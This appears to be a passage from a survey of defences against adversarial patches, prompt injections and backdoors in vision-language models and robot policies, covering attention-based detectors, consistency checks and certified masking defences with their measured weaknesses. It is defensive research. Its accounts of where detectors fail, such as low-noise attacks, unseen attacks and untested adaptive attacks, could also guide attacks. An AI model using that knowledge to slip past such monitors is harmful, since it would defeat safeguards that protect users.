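Using a second type of map helps only partly to detect patches hidden from the first. In an occlusion map, the adversarial patches that Subramanya and colleagues had hidden from Grad-CAM still received 32 per cent of the total value, about four times their share of the area. Ordinary adversarial patches received 80 per cent.

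### Detectors for vision-language models

*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an early detector for VLMs, uses the overall pattern of attention instead of the brightest region. The researchers asked InstructBLIP an irrelevant question about each image, such as "Is there a clock?", and recorded the attention from the first word of its answer to each of 32 image tokens in each layer. They then trained a linear classifier on these attention values, using 5,000 clean images and 5,000 with faint noise of up to 8/255 per pixel.

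On new images with the same kind of noise, PIP caught 96.5 per cent of attacks with 1 per cent false alarms. On images from a different dataset, it caught 93.8 per cent, but false alarms rose to 10 per cent. It caught only 38 per cent of attacks when the noise was limited to 2/255. The researchers attribute some of the false alarms to unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms come from clean images, so a change in those images is a likelier cause. They did not test an adaptive attack. PIP also does not show where in an image the attack is, so a defender can reject a suspicious image but not repair it.

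Attention can also reveal prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads. Attention Tracker, a detector from 2025, uses a few attention heads that shift from the user's instruction to the planted one during an attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested it on text prompts with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts per model. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. PIShield, included for comparison, is a classifier trained on the model's hidden state to recognise planted instructions.

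| Detector | Model | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma 4 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | Qwen3.6 | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield | Gemma 4 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention did much better on the attacks that worked. This is expected if attention tracks what the answer depends on, because a model that ignores a planted instruction doesn't base its answer on it. PIShield did better on the attacks that failed, perhaps because a blatant instruction is easy to both recognise and refuse. Differences in wording or length between the two groups of attacks could also explain part of the pattern.

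Gupta and Tembey did not choose a threshold, so they report no false-alarm rate. They strengthened some of the attacks against the models but not against the detectors, a test they left to future work. For VLMs, *Seeing No Evil* (2026) describes a monitor that flags an input when too little of the model's attention goes to the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions.

Attention entropy is of limited use for detecting planted triggers. According to *TCAP* (2026), it drops little unless the trigger is confined to one place. *EntropyScan* (2026) uses visual attention entropy to detect whether a VLM contains a backdoor, but *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* found that average attention entropy on clean text was about the same in clean and backdoored language models.

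Some newer detectors do not use maps. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) crops, blurs and compresses an image in ten ways and checks whether the encoder's output stays similar, with a threshold set to allow 5 per cent false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares an image with many general text prompts and examines the pattern of match scores. It also tests this method against attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. *MPIDetector* (2026) uses a language model's reasoning to detect instructions hidden in images or text. These methods avoid the problem of a misleading map, but they do not by themselves show which region to remove.

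### Detectors for robots

Adversarial patches often capture a robot policy's attention, but so do the gripper and the object it is handling. To account for this in OpenVLA, *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's joint positions to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It discounts attention there and flags other regions that keep attracting attention. It then tries several edits to each flagged region, favouring those that draw attention away from the region and make the robot's next action more certain. If no edit qualifies, it leaves the image unchanged.

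Under one attack, the robot completed 52.9 per cent of its attempts with RECLAIM and none without it. Across four attacks, the success rate with RECLAIM was between 38 and 55 per cent, well below the roughly 75 per cent that OpenVLA achieves without an attack. Each decision took about half a second. All four attacks were developed without knowledge of RECLAIM, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would work against an adaptive attacker. They also come from attacked runs and do not measure how often the system edits clean images.

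*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses a map only after detecting an attack. Its detector, for OpenVLA and π0, compares where the arm should be with where the visual tokens look most like a robot arm. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the detector computes a gradient map of it. It excludes the real arm, which is also bright on this map, and blocks the highest-ranked tokens one after another until the mismatch falls below the threshold. Wang and colleagues report that two adaptive attacks designed to avoid detection became less effective as attacks.

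A robot's joint sensors provide information that a patch in the camera image can't alter. A VLM that receives a single photograph from a stranger has no such information to check the image against, so this approach doesn't transfer to it directly.

### Protecting regions in advance

To prevent attacks rather than detect them, some defenders want to use a map of a clean image to decide which regions to guard, for example by checking for stickers only around the bus. This requires the clean map to predict where attacks can succeed. The corner patches covered none of the main object, yet the ordinary version still succeeded on nearly every photograph. Checking only the bright regions of the map would have left that corner unchecked.

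Certified defences guarantee the right answer on certain images against any single adversarial patch up to a stated size, wherever the attacker puts it, so they don't need to predict its position. PatchCleanser, which Chen and colleagues describe as a defence with two rounds of masking, starts with a set of masks large and numerous enough that at least one will completely cover any such patch. It classifies the image under each mask and accepts the answer if all the results match. If they differ, it keeps the mask that produced each minority answer and adds every other mask in turn. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer stays the same under all these second masks. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

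Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. In the attacked image, the mask that covers the patch removes everything the attacker added, so the answer under that mask is right and stays right when any second mask is added. If the classifier gives a wrong answer under another mask, adding the covering mask corrects it. The defense therefore always returns the right answer, although the defender never learns where the patch was.

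The guarantee covers an image only if the classifier is right under every pair of masks, and 36 masks make 630 pairs. If the bus is far enough away to fit under one mask, the image cannot qualify. Masking can also change the answer to a clean image, and the extra runs take time.

PatchGuard, another certified defence, restricts the classifier so that each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can then affect only a few features, and the defence masks the area with the strongest evidence for a class. In the ImageNet comparison by Chen and colleagues, PatchGuard had a robust accuracy of 11.7 per cent and a false-positive rate of 44.7 per cent, which they attribute to the restricted classifier's lower accuracy on clean images. Jujutsu's robust accuracy was 77.5 per cent, but that figure applies only to the attacks tested, while PatchGuard's is a guaranteed minimum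 against any patch of the stated size.

These guarantees do not cover faint noise spread over the whole image, because a mask would have to hide the entire image to remove it. They are also easier to apply to classifiers than to VLMs. A defender could use two rounds of masking for a short answer such as "red", but a long caption may change whenever a mask hides an object, so there may be no single answer that stays the same across masks.
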